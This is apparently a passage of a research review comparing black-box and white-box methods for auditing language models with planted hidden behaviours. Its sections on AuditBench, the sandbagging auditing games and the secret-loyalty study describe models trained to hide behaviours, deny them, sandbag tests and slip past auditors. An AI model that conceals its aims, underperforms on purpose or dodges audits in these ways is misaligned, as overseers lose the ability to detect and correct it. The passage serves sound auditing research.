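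The ten guesses matter because a real audit has no judge who knows the answer. A developer would have to check all ten suspicions about a model, and AuditBench's success rate doesn't account for the work of checking the wrong ones. Because this affects every tool in the comparison, it casts less doubt on the ranking of the tools than on the claim that auditors can already find what they need.

### Which models the black-box tools solved

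The average of 58.0% for scaffolded text completion combines very different results.

| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Scaffolded text completion | White-box tools on average, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Imitation of rewritten answers | 86.6% | 6.7 points higher |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 82.6% | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Imitation of rewritten answers | About 31% over both transcript groups | About the same |
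| Transcripts | KTO | At most 2.1 points above plain chat | 3.8 points lower |

The figure of about 31% follows from the others because each group contains 14 models. Nearly all of the tool's advantage therefore comes from the document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that document training suits the tool, which prompts models to continue the kind of text they were trained on.

The second row is the best evidence that it is hard for a model to hide a behaviour when given unfamiliar inputs. In the launch version, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any training against confession and on about 2% after KTO, so by that measure they had learned to hide the behaviour. Yet scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in more than four out of five audits of the corrected models.

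The last row gives that claim much less support. These models were trained on transcripts to show the behaviour and with KTO not to confess it. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat on them, and the tools averaged 22.2%. With only 224 audits per tool in this group, chance alone could produce a gain of 2.1 points, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped. Part of the reason may be that the researchers tuned the tools on 12 models that all had the imitation form of training, so the tools were not adjusted for the hardest group.

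White-box tools did best where black-box tools also did best. For example, one model was trained on documents to oppose AI regulation. When the model had the imitation form of training, the agent found this opposition in one of 16 audits using plain chat. The sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by showing features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. The activation oracle raised it to 14. Both tools beat plain chat, but scaffolded prefills and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 without access to activations.

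That comparison still doesn't meet the marginal-value standard, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent only one extra tool at a time. They measured what an activation oracle adds to plain chat, not what it adds to scaffolded text completion. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 15 of the 16 audits of the model that opposed regulation, so an oracle could have added at most one more success. The transcript-trained models left much more room for improvement, and an audit that combined both kinds of tool might have found behaviours that neither found alone.

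The white-box average also includes honesty steering, which did far worse than any other tool. Over all four groups, the white-box tools' gains and losses roughly cancel out. Without honesty steering, the other four white-box tools would average a few points above plain chat, still far below the scaffolded tools.

### Contextual Optimism

Sheshadri and colleagues call one of the 14 behaviours Contextual Optimism. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing odd. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and no white-box tool helped.

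With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained model. Both models had been through the imitation form of training against confession. They wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent presented itself as staff from different AI companies and saw the favouritism.

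The transcript-trained model learned something about who its users had been, which is surprising because training never rewarded it for predicting what users wrote. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, only on the assistant's messages. One plausible explanation is that a model uses the same weights to process both speakers' messages. To learn when to be positive, the model had to respond to signs that it was talking to someone from Anthropic, and that change may also have made such people more likely to appear in the conversations it generates.

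This supports the view that hiding is hard. Leaving user messages out of the loss is an obvious way to stop a model from reproducing them, but it wasn't enough here. To close the leak, a developer would have had to think of user persona sampling and train against it directly.

The failure of the white-box tools is harder to interpret. The agent received the output of the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle for 50 fixed, generic prompts. If the model's activations reflect its favouritism only when a user seems to come from Anthropic, those outputs may have contained no sign of it. The scaffolded tools could write new inputs and follow up hints. AuditBench therefore compares finished tools, and automatic prompt writing accounts for much of the black-box lead. Researchers could build the same help into a white-box tool, for example by reading activations on 100 varied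 prompts. Under the marginal-value standard, they would need to build and test that tool before asking auditors to use it.

### When a tool finds evidence and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read everything a tool had produced and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided separately whether each output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the **tool-to-agent gap** and give three reasons for it.

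Agents often underuse tools. In two thirds of audits, agents given text completion without scaffolding never called it. On the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. They also wrote weak prefills, often choosing words the model would probably have said anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

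The third reason is that recognising the right answer is easier than thinking of it. One AuditBench model writes the expected test results into its code when it can't solve a programming problem, and presents this as a real solution. The sparse autoencoder produced directly relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They made a similar mistake with text when Petri accurately described a model's rising enthusiasm and they took it for flattery.

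A white-box tool's low score can reflect the limits of the agent using it as well as the tool's own. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. But stronger agents would also write better prefills and ask better questions, so it isn't clear that white-box tools would catch up.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, doubts that small differences between agents matter much at this stage. Commenting on Marks's essay, he argued that most auditing methods score close to 0% or 100% on any given test model, so he cares much more about whether a tool obviously helps a lot than whether it takes an agent from 50% to 60%. Scaffolded text completion clearly meets that standard on document-trained models, but no tool meets it on the hardest group.

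### How far the result counts against interpretability

In the online discussion of AuditBench, one commenter called it "a meaningful negative update" on using top-down interpretability for auditing. Top-down methods look for a property such as dishonesty in the activations without working out the whole computation. Training against confession targets only what the model writes, so one would expect it to hurt methods that read text and leave methods that read activations mostly unharmed. The commenter had even worried that the comparison would be unfair to black-box tools, but the training hurt the white-box tools about as much. The commenter still thought it fairly likely that white-box tools would help detect coherent misalignment, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

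A second commenter agreed but narrowed the conclusion. AuditBench tested the best current methods, and the range of possible white-box methods is very broad, so the commenter took the result mostly as evidence against these particular tools and against the idea that the field has made much progress. The commenter saw it as weaker evidence against undiscovered methods, though researchers have put a decent amount of effort into finding them, and each disappointing result makes the next attempt look a little less promising.

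*NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small experiment from 2026, tested a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, on AuditBench models with and without training against confession, and found a similar loss. One part of the autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a second part tries to rebuild the activation from that description. When descriptions were selected one way, a language model guessing the behaviour from them scored 0.40 on models without that training, 0.31 with the imitation form and zero with KTO. Selecting at random worked better overall, but its score still fell by 93% under KTO. When a judge already knew the behaviour and only had to recognise evidence of it, the score for the first selection method fell from about 0.18 to 0.08 under KTO. The descriptions apparently still contained some information, but usually too little to suggest the right hypothesis.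 The experiment had five runs per model and no black-box tool for comparison.

Marks has suggested another reason why white-box tools keep losing to black-box baselines. Commenting on disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, he wrote that these show the limits of interpretability in general in that setting, where he had seen no strong reason to expect it to help. He was disappointed by researchers' choice of applications. Interpretability can add little when the text already contains the answer.

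The same question arises when auditors compare two versions of a model, a task called model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) state their result in the title of their paper, *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*. In these black-box baselines, a language model can look for differences by reading what the two versions write. The result supports applying the marginal-value standard outside auditing games, since anyone proposing a method that compares activations now has a simple baseline to beat.

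The evidence on this task is mixed, however. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who tested an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so the agent's success may depend partly on how researchers make test models.

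### Noticing that models have begun to hide better

On this view, auditors should use text-only methods until models hide better, which means they must be able to notice when that happens. But if a safe model and a very good concealer give the same answers to every test, an auditor who relies only on text can't tell them apart.

A small calculation shows what this does to a clean audit. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and suppose an audit finds such a behaviour with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

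0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9].

Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in about 85% of audits of AuditBench's document-trained models. If the new model hides its behaviour no better than those models, a clean audit lowers the chance that it has the behaviour from 10% to 1.7%. The tool succeeded in only about 31% of audits of the transcript-trained models, and at that rate a clean audit lowers the chance to 7.1%. If the new model's text never reveals the behaviour, the chance stays at 10%. The clean result looks the same in all three cases, so the auditor needs other evidence to estimate the detection rate, *d*.

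Clean results over several generations of models could therefore mean either that developers have become better at preventing hidden behaviours or that models have become better at hiding them.

Models could become better at hiding their aims without anyone intending it. A comment under the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that asking models about their aims, or using prefills, looks so powerful because training has put little pressure on the tested models' output. Developers examine the output of commercial models closely and may train away whatever looks bad, which could remove the signs of a hidden aim but leave the aim in place. Greenblatt likewise doesn't expect behavioural testing to work on the AI systems that worry him most. He sees a decent chance that very powerful systems will still conceal badly, which he says would make them much easier to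 audit.

Confessions aren't a dependable signal either, because models sometimes confess to things that aren't true. Roger reports that open-ended prefills like those in AuditBench sometimes lead Claude models to say that they secretly maximise engagement, or that they want to fill the world with paperclips, a stock example of a misguided AI goal. He doesn't think these answers reveal anything deep about the models. If some confessions are play-acting, fewer confessions might only mean that newer models play along less often.

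Text could still give some warning. If a model misbehaved in use after passing its audits, developers could learn that the audits had missed something, but only if the behaviour had visible effects, and only after the harm had begun. Developers can also make audits harder to distinguish from ordinary use, so that a model has less chance to behave well only when tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for its tests of whether models cheat on programming tasks. A score for how realistic the test conversations looked beside real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because those models evidently weren't cheating much less in the less realistic tests. But many of the improved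 tests still looked less real than actual use, so a more observant model could have recognised them.

In research Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, natural language autoencoders found signs in a model's activations that it suspected a test, even when its text didn't mention any suspicion. These signs appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the tool were detecting real suspicion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't check the readings against what the model believes. Even so, a rise in unspoken suspicion would be a reason to trust clean audits less, and an auditor who reads only text would miss it.

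### Preparing for the change

One answer to the problem is to keep developing white-box tools without relying on them yet. A developer would audit with text and fund interpretability as one of several safeguards, none of them highly reliable. The main argument for starting early is that usable tools take time to build. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use the output of their sparse autoencoder and activation oracle. Test models also take time. Marks estimates that the original auditing-game model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. A laboratory that began only after its text-based audits had failed would lack working tools for some time.

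If text-only methods beat a white-box tool on every available test model, developers have no evidence that the tool will work as a safeguard once those methods fail. Continued research therefore has to include building models on which text-only methods fail. Roger wrote in comments on Marks's essay that most of the value in evaluation lies in finding test models on which existing methods realistically score 0%, and that most of the value in developing techniques lies in finding ones that then score close to 100% on those models.

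His proposal also suggests a second answer, which is for a developer to commit in advance to a specific result that would end its reliance on text. It would do this before commercial pressure or a run of clean audits makes that inconvenient. The result would have to come from models with planted secrets, since only then does anyone know what the audit should have found. For instance, the developer could plant secrets in each new generation of its models and stop relying on text alone once text-only audits no longer find most of them.

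Such a trigger replaces a guess about *d* with a measurement, but only for planted secrets. A model that had developed its own reasons for secrecy might hide its secrets better or worse. The trigger also has to specify what the developer does once it is met. On AuditBench's hardest models, black-box tools no longer added anything to plain chat, so a rule based only on the failure of text-based methods might already be met. White-box tools did slightly worse than plain chat on the same models, so a developer who switched to them at that point would have gained nothing.

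## What happens to black-box methods when concealment improves

The leak argument predicts that text-only methods will lose more accuracy than white-box ones as models get better at concealment. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this prediction because each involved something that made the model's text less informative: a harder task, imitation of a weaker model, a behaviour that appears only in rare situations, or false explanations. A study tests the whole prediction only if someone also tried white-box methods on the same models.

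### Underperforming on purpose

**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance on a test. It worries developers because they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. It is also hard to detect from text because the main visible sign is a wrong answer, and honest models also give wrong answers.

In July 2025 Bloom and Cooney introduced early results from the UK AI Security Institute on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The institute's researchers first told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to underperform subtly on mostly multiple-choice tests. Another language model, acting as a black-box monitor, read the model's written reasoning but not the instruction. The monitor did worse as the questions got harder, apparently because it could solve the easy ones itself and treated wrong answers as suspicious. A linear probe trained on activations from the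 model pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person did well throughout.

The next experiment used the larger Llama 3.3 70B and hacking challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The monitor's AUROC was 0.74, where 0.5 is random guessing, and the probe's was 0.97 to 0.99. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts (15 of only 17) and flagged 2% of the honest ones.

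Concealment had not improved in this experiment. On tasks with written reasoning, the larger model did not sandbag consistently when told to be subtle, so the researchers told it to do very badly instead. It sometimes submitted "Fake flag" as its answer. The monitor still had difficulty detecting the sandbagging, because there are many ways to fail a complex task honestly.

The probe's lead is also less certain than it looks, because the activations it read could contain traces of the instruction to sandbag, which the monitor never saw. A commenter argued that this made it impossible to tell whether the probe had detected the instruction or the model's own thinking about sandbagging, and the researchers agreed that they lacked strong evidence. They also trained four models to sandbag without being told to. The probe caught clearly fewer cases on these models at a low false-alarm rate, though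 the size of the drop varied. The instruction may have been helping the probe, or fine-tuning may have changed the activations it relied on.

The institute also searched 2,700 records of its past tests of AI agents for signs of sandbagging. A black-box monitor flagged 12, all of them false alarms. The same monitor had caught 84% of the synthetic sandbagging examples that the researchers generated to test it. However, their prompt for those examples told the model to leave notes about its strategy, so the 84% is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a model that underperforms silently.

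### A game against deliberate opponents

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors against people trying to fool them. A red team from the institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, prepared five models. A blue team that didn't know how the red team had made the models had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Each sandbagger had a password that unlocked its full ability. With the password, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test, which proved it had been underperforming. The red team could also give models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. For comparison, the blue team had one weak model it knew to be honest, Llama 3.1 8B.

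In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running linear probes. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. A judgment counted as correct if the team assigned a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
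| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests, imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model, Oak, right in the first phase and two models right in the second. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak on a set of reasoning problems where Oak wasn't sandbagging. It estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, which was correct. The estimates may also be exaggerated, since the rules rewarded extreme ones.

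The blue team had probes from the start, so these scores don't measure black-box methods alone. But the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, and after the first phase it reported that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

### Why imitation leaves the text uninformative

Cedar began as Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained it to answer as the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B would, mistakes included, unless it received the password. An auditor reading its answers has to decide between a weak model and a strong one imitating a weak one. By Bayes' rule,

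odds of sandbagging after reading = odds before × P(text | imitator) / P(text | weak model).

If the imitation is perfect, the last fraction equals 1 for every possible text, so reading the text provides no evidence. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, though it would eventually expose a rare leak in an imperfect imitation. Cedar's imitation only had to be close enough that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

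When the text is uninformative, the auditor's conclusion depends on what they expected beforehand. Yew really was the weak model, with extra layers that did nothing, yet the blue team gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging and gave the model imitating it 25%. They had expected the models under test to be more capable than the trusted one, and became suspicious when Yew was not.

An earlier practice game, which also had two sandbaggers based on Llama 3.3 70B, suggests that the method of concealment affected detection. The red team had trained one, Tarun, on answers from a model told to make mistakes. Tarun sometimes made obviously intentional errors, and the blue team caught it by reading transcripts. The other imitated a weaker model, and prompting it raised only moderate suspicion. The blue team didn't wrongly accuse any of the benign models, which had no distracting habits in that game.

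Prompting for better performance failed in the final game because benign models improved too. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other standing instructions, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Many of these raised the benign models' scores at least as much as Cedar's.

User persona sampling also failed. In their commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom suggest this was probably because the sandbaggers didn't strongly identify as sandbaggers. Cywiński and colleagues' models had a word, an instruction or a user's gender to reveal, whereas Cedar had learned to answer like a weaker model and may have had no statement about itself to leak. Cedar's success therefore shows that text-only methods can miss a hidden habit, but it is weaker evidence about a model that knows what it is hiding. Another model, Willow, would have tested this better because its training made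 it more likely to see itself as underperforming on purpose, but it wasn't ready in time.

### What the probes added

Linear probes, a white-box method, were the best method of the first phase, and they beat text-only methods on Cedar, the model on which text-only methods did worst. The probes' deception scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. Later analysis found that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were correct.

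The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes also raised false alarms on Baobab because they responded to double negatives. The red team had chosen this habit because it had seen double negatives set off probes on other models. The auditors could see which phrases set off the probes but had no good way to correct for them. Maple's scores looked high only against the small set of ordinary chats that the blue team used as a baseline, and the difference disappeared with a larger set.

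Oak's probe failed, giving no higher scores when Oak was sandbagging than when Oak had the password. The blue team wasn't misled, because they had tested the probe by telling Oak to sandbag and had seen that the scores didn't rise.

The rules favored white-box methods in one respect. The red team could train its models against black-box monitors like those it expected the blue team to use, but not against white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues wanted to represent a developer that keeps its white-box tools out of training. The probe results on Cedar therefore come from a model that was not trained directly against probes, and such training might make a model harder for probes to catch.

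The researchers tried other white-box methods only after they knew which models were sandbagging, and the results were inconclusive. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to errors and refusals in the sandbagging models, but the strongest feature in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests also related to refusal. Adding random noise to a model's weights raised its best score by an average of about 9% on tasks where it was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't. In models that had been told to sandbag rather than trained to, noise had typically doubled the score.

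### Training the ability back

The blue team had its biggest success with fine-tuning. For each test, they trained the audited model repeatedly on a single correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been underperforming, and the estimated probability that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%.

The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. When they tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. A rise after training therefore mixes recovered ability with ordinary improvement. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted weak model gained 10 on some reasoning problems. So Taylor and colleagues consider training better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

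The contrast between black-box and white-box methods tends to leave out fine-tuning. It counts as white-box because it requires access to the model's weights, but the auditor only has to compare test scores before and after, not interpret activations. If a developer can restore a model's full ability by fine-tuning on one worked example, it can measure that ability without first finding out whether the model was sandbagging. In that case, the failure of text-only methods on Cedar is a weaker argument for tools that read activations than it first appears.

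Training on examples from one test often restored Cedar's ability on others, but it did almost nothing for Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. An auditor therefore needs examples of the kind of task on which the model sandbags, with answers that someone can check. The method also doesn't transfer easily to other secrets. Training a model on a harmless answer to a political question teaches it to give that answer, but doesn't show whether it has a hidden loyalty. Taylor and colleagues add that models with passwords may be unusually easy to restore, and that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging could perform well in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

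### A loyalty that auditors rarely trigger

An auditor can also miss a behaviour because it almost never appears. Roger had called for test models on which existing methods realistically score 0%, and he helped build some for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. He and Alfie Lamerton trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models encourage harmful action when a user with extreme views wants to help that politician, and otherwise behave normally.

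At all three model sizes, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about other politicians. This selectivity depended on training the models to refuse in near-miss cases. A 7-billion-parameter model without this training showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, so an auditor would have had more ways to find it.

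The researchers ran five black-box techniques, including prefills and user persona sampling, at five levels of auditor knowledge. For each model and level, the table gives the share of 150 samples that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
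| 3. As level 2, plus the condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Only the first two levels resemble an audit in which nobody has a specific suspicion. A zero there is striking, but if the true leak rate were 0.1%, even 150 independent samples would contain no leaks about 86% of the time, and these samples came from only 50 hand-written prompts, each used three times. The researchers didn't try the scaffolded tools that did best on AuditBench.

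Petri did little better at the first four levels, where its scores barely separated the loyal models from unmodified ones. At the fifth level, human readers found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one. But they also found apparently loyal behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training, so an auditor who saw one of those conversations could easily have accused the wrong model.

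An auditor could in principle try every plausible politician with every plausible condition. Testing 100 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the true condition might not be among the 50.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each mix for how concerning they were as training data, without telling it what to look for.

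| Share of training data that was planted | Conversations given the top rating | How many of those were planted | Loyal behaviour in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 55.5% |

Random samples of 100 conversations from these mixes would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted ones, so probably between a third and a half of the planted conversations received the top rating. Finding one is enough to start an investigation. As in the auditing game of 2025, access to the training data helped the auditors more than clever questioning did. The approach depends on the developer keeping the data and on the planted examples looking suspicious, and the researchers warn that more careful attackers could use data that looks harmless.

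The researchers tried no white-box methods on these models, though they encourage others to. The study therefore shows that several black-box methods fail on a narrow behaviour, but not whether reading activations would help. Reading them might not help if they carry signs of the loyalty only when the condition holds. The behaviour also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, even when Petri was given the condition and the politician. Some of the apparent concealment may therefore be the result of training that tied the behaviour too closely to one style of conversation.

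Cedar, Oak and the loyal models each hide a single conditional behaviour. A model that pursued a broad aim in many situations would give auditors more chances to notice it. So the failures of text-only methods so far don't show that such a model could escape those methods.

### When a model explains itself falsely

The studies above varied concealment together with other factors, such as the task or the benign models. *Pando* comes closer to a controlled experiment. It uses 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named details, such as the car's age and colour. Each copy follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of these details. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them with a false rule based on other details, and a third did not learn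 to explain them.

The auditor, a language model, sees ten cases with the audited model's decisions and may also receive the output of one tool. It proposes a rule, and a second language model uses that rule to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 more cases. The prefill is the decision and the word "because".

| What the auditor had | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
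|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also an explanation from a prefill | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Also the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Also a traced circuit | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Ten decisions, with a vote over possible rules | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

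Each average has a margin of error of about two points. Gradients measure how much the model's decision would shift if its representation of each detail changed slightly. Relevance patching is another way to estimate how much each detail contributed to the decision.

The prefill was the best method when models' explanations were true, but it did worse than using no tool when they were false. It scored 8.7 points lower with false explanations than with true ones, while relevance patching scored 0.7 points lower. We would expect this pattern if the leak argument is right.

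However, most white-box tools added nothing in any condition. Whether a detail belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Another 47% of the logit lens variation depended on which detail it was. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected what the case was about, while the relevance patching scores reflected what the model did with it. Better hiding doesn't help every white-box method, and here it didn't help the ones auditors commonly use.

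A black-box method also came very close to the best white-box one. The method, shown in the last row of the table, is a program with no language model that considers many possible rules that fit the ten decisions and predicts by majority vote. When explanations were false, it scored 78.5%, against 78.7% for relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, and relevance patching was still better at identifying which details mattered. But the comparison shows that a false explanation misleads only an auditor who relies on it, because the decisions themselves remain visible.

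The researchers also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor, the tool raises accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where I is the information that the tool's output gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation already reveals the rule, that information is close to zero, which is the elicitation confounder in mathematical form. The limit doesn't guarantee a gain when the text is uninformative, since the tool's output may be uninformative too.

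Reading internals helped most when the auditor had little other evidence. When the auditor saw three decisions instead of ten and explanations were missing or false, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than using the decisions alone. When the rules used four details, no method scored far above chance. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours testing 78 ways to improve the auditor, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

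*Pando* is the clearest case so far in which white-box methods kept working as text became less reliable. On AuditBench's hardest models, by contrast, the white-box tools did slightly worse than plain chat. *Pando*'s models are small and follow artificial rules. They hide their reasons but not their decisions, whereas Cedar hid its ability and the loyal models rarely showed their behaviour at all. Wang and colleagues have since repeated the test on retrained versions of some of *Pando*'s models.

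## Whether methods that read internals hold up on more realistic test models

Black-box methods would find fewer hidden behaviours in test models that leaked less. That would strengthen the case for white-box methods only if those methods still worked on the new models. The way researchers train a behaviour into a model affects both its text and its activations, so a change in training that removes evidence from one may also remove it from the other.

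This possibility leads to a third view, that current model organisms make both kinds of method look stronger than they are. Prompting benefits because the models' secrets leak into text, and interpretability benefits because heavy training on a single subject leaves marks in their activations. If so, comparing the methods on these models mostly measures which flaw is larger. Heavy training left such marks in the first versions of two of Cywiński and colleagues' models.

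### Traces of narrow training

The main evidence about activations comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on texts about one subject.

The researchers fed the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the activations in the middle layer of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, then averaged over all the passages:

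*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before fine-tuning).

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had changed the model only when its subject came up, these averages would contain little information about that subject.

The differences contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. The researchers converted them into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related technique that inserts an activation into a prompt and records which word the model produces next. With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. One model had learned to love cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, and its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added the differences to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they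 asked a model trained on false facts about cakes for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake baking method.

They then gave these results to an investigator agent and had it audit 33 model organisms. A judge graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. For most models, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

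| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

Every prompt went to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so the agents without activation differences could also compare the two. The large gap between agents with and without activation differences measures what the tool adds to chatting, as the marginal-value standard requires. But chatting is a weak baseline, because the black-box agents had none of the scaffolded tools that did best on AuditBench. Most of the 33 models also weren't trained to hide anything. A model trained on false facts about cakes will state them when asked about cakes, so the agent's main difficulty was thinking of the subject. The black-box agents did very well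 on the Taboo models, whose responses openly revealed that they had been trained on a guessing game.

### Why the traces may be artificial

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its prediction error by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about something else.

To test this, they removed the trace while the model processed text. Let *P* be the projection onto the direction of *δ*. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

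*P* · *h*(before) + (*I* − *P*) · *h*(after),

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. In all three models they tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. In two of the three, it made predictions on ordinary text better, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The third model did slightly worse on ordinary text, but it did about as badly when the researchers swapped activations along unrelated directions.

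Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding 4,000 passages already made a clear difference, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 passages reduced the traces to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly.

Minder and colleagues also found that turning a text predictor into a general chatbot left little or no detectable trace, and that training on a moderately narrow field left a partial one. The agent could still identify a narrowly trained model's subject when the researchers subtracted the activations of the version from before chat training, so the narrow trace remained detectable despite the broader training. If a commercial model acquired a hidden aim gradually from varied data, an auditor probably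 couldn't rely on such a trace. The method's 91% is therefore better evidence of how researchers make test models than of how well the method would work on the models people use.

### One direction in the weights

Auditors can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix of weight changes into a sum of simple parts, ordered by strength:

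Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …

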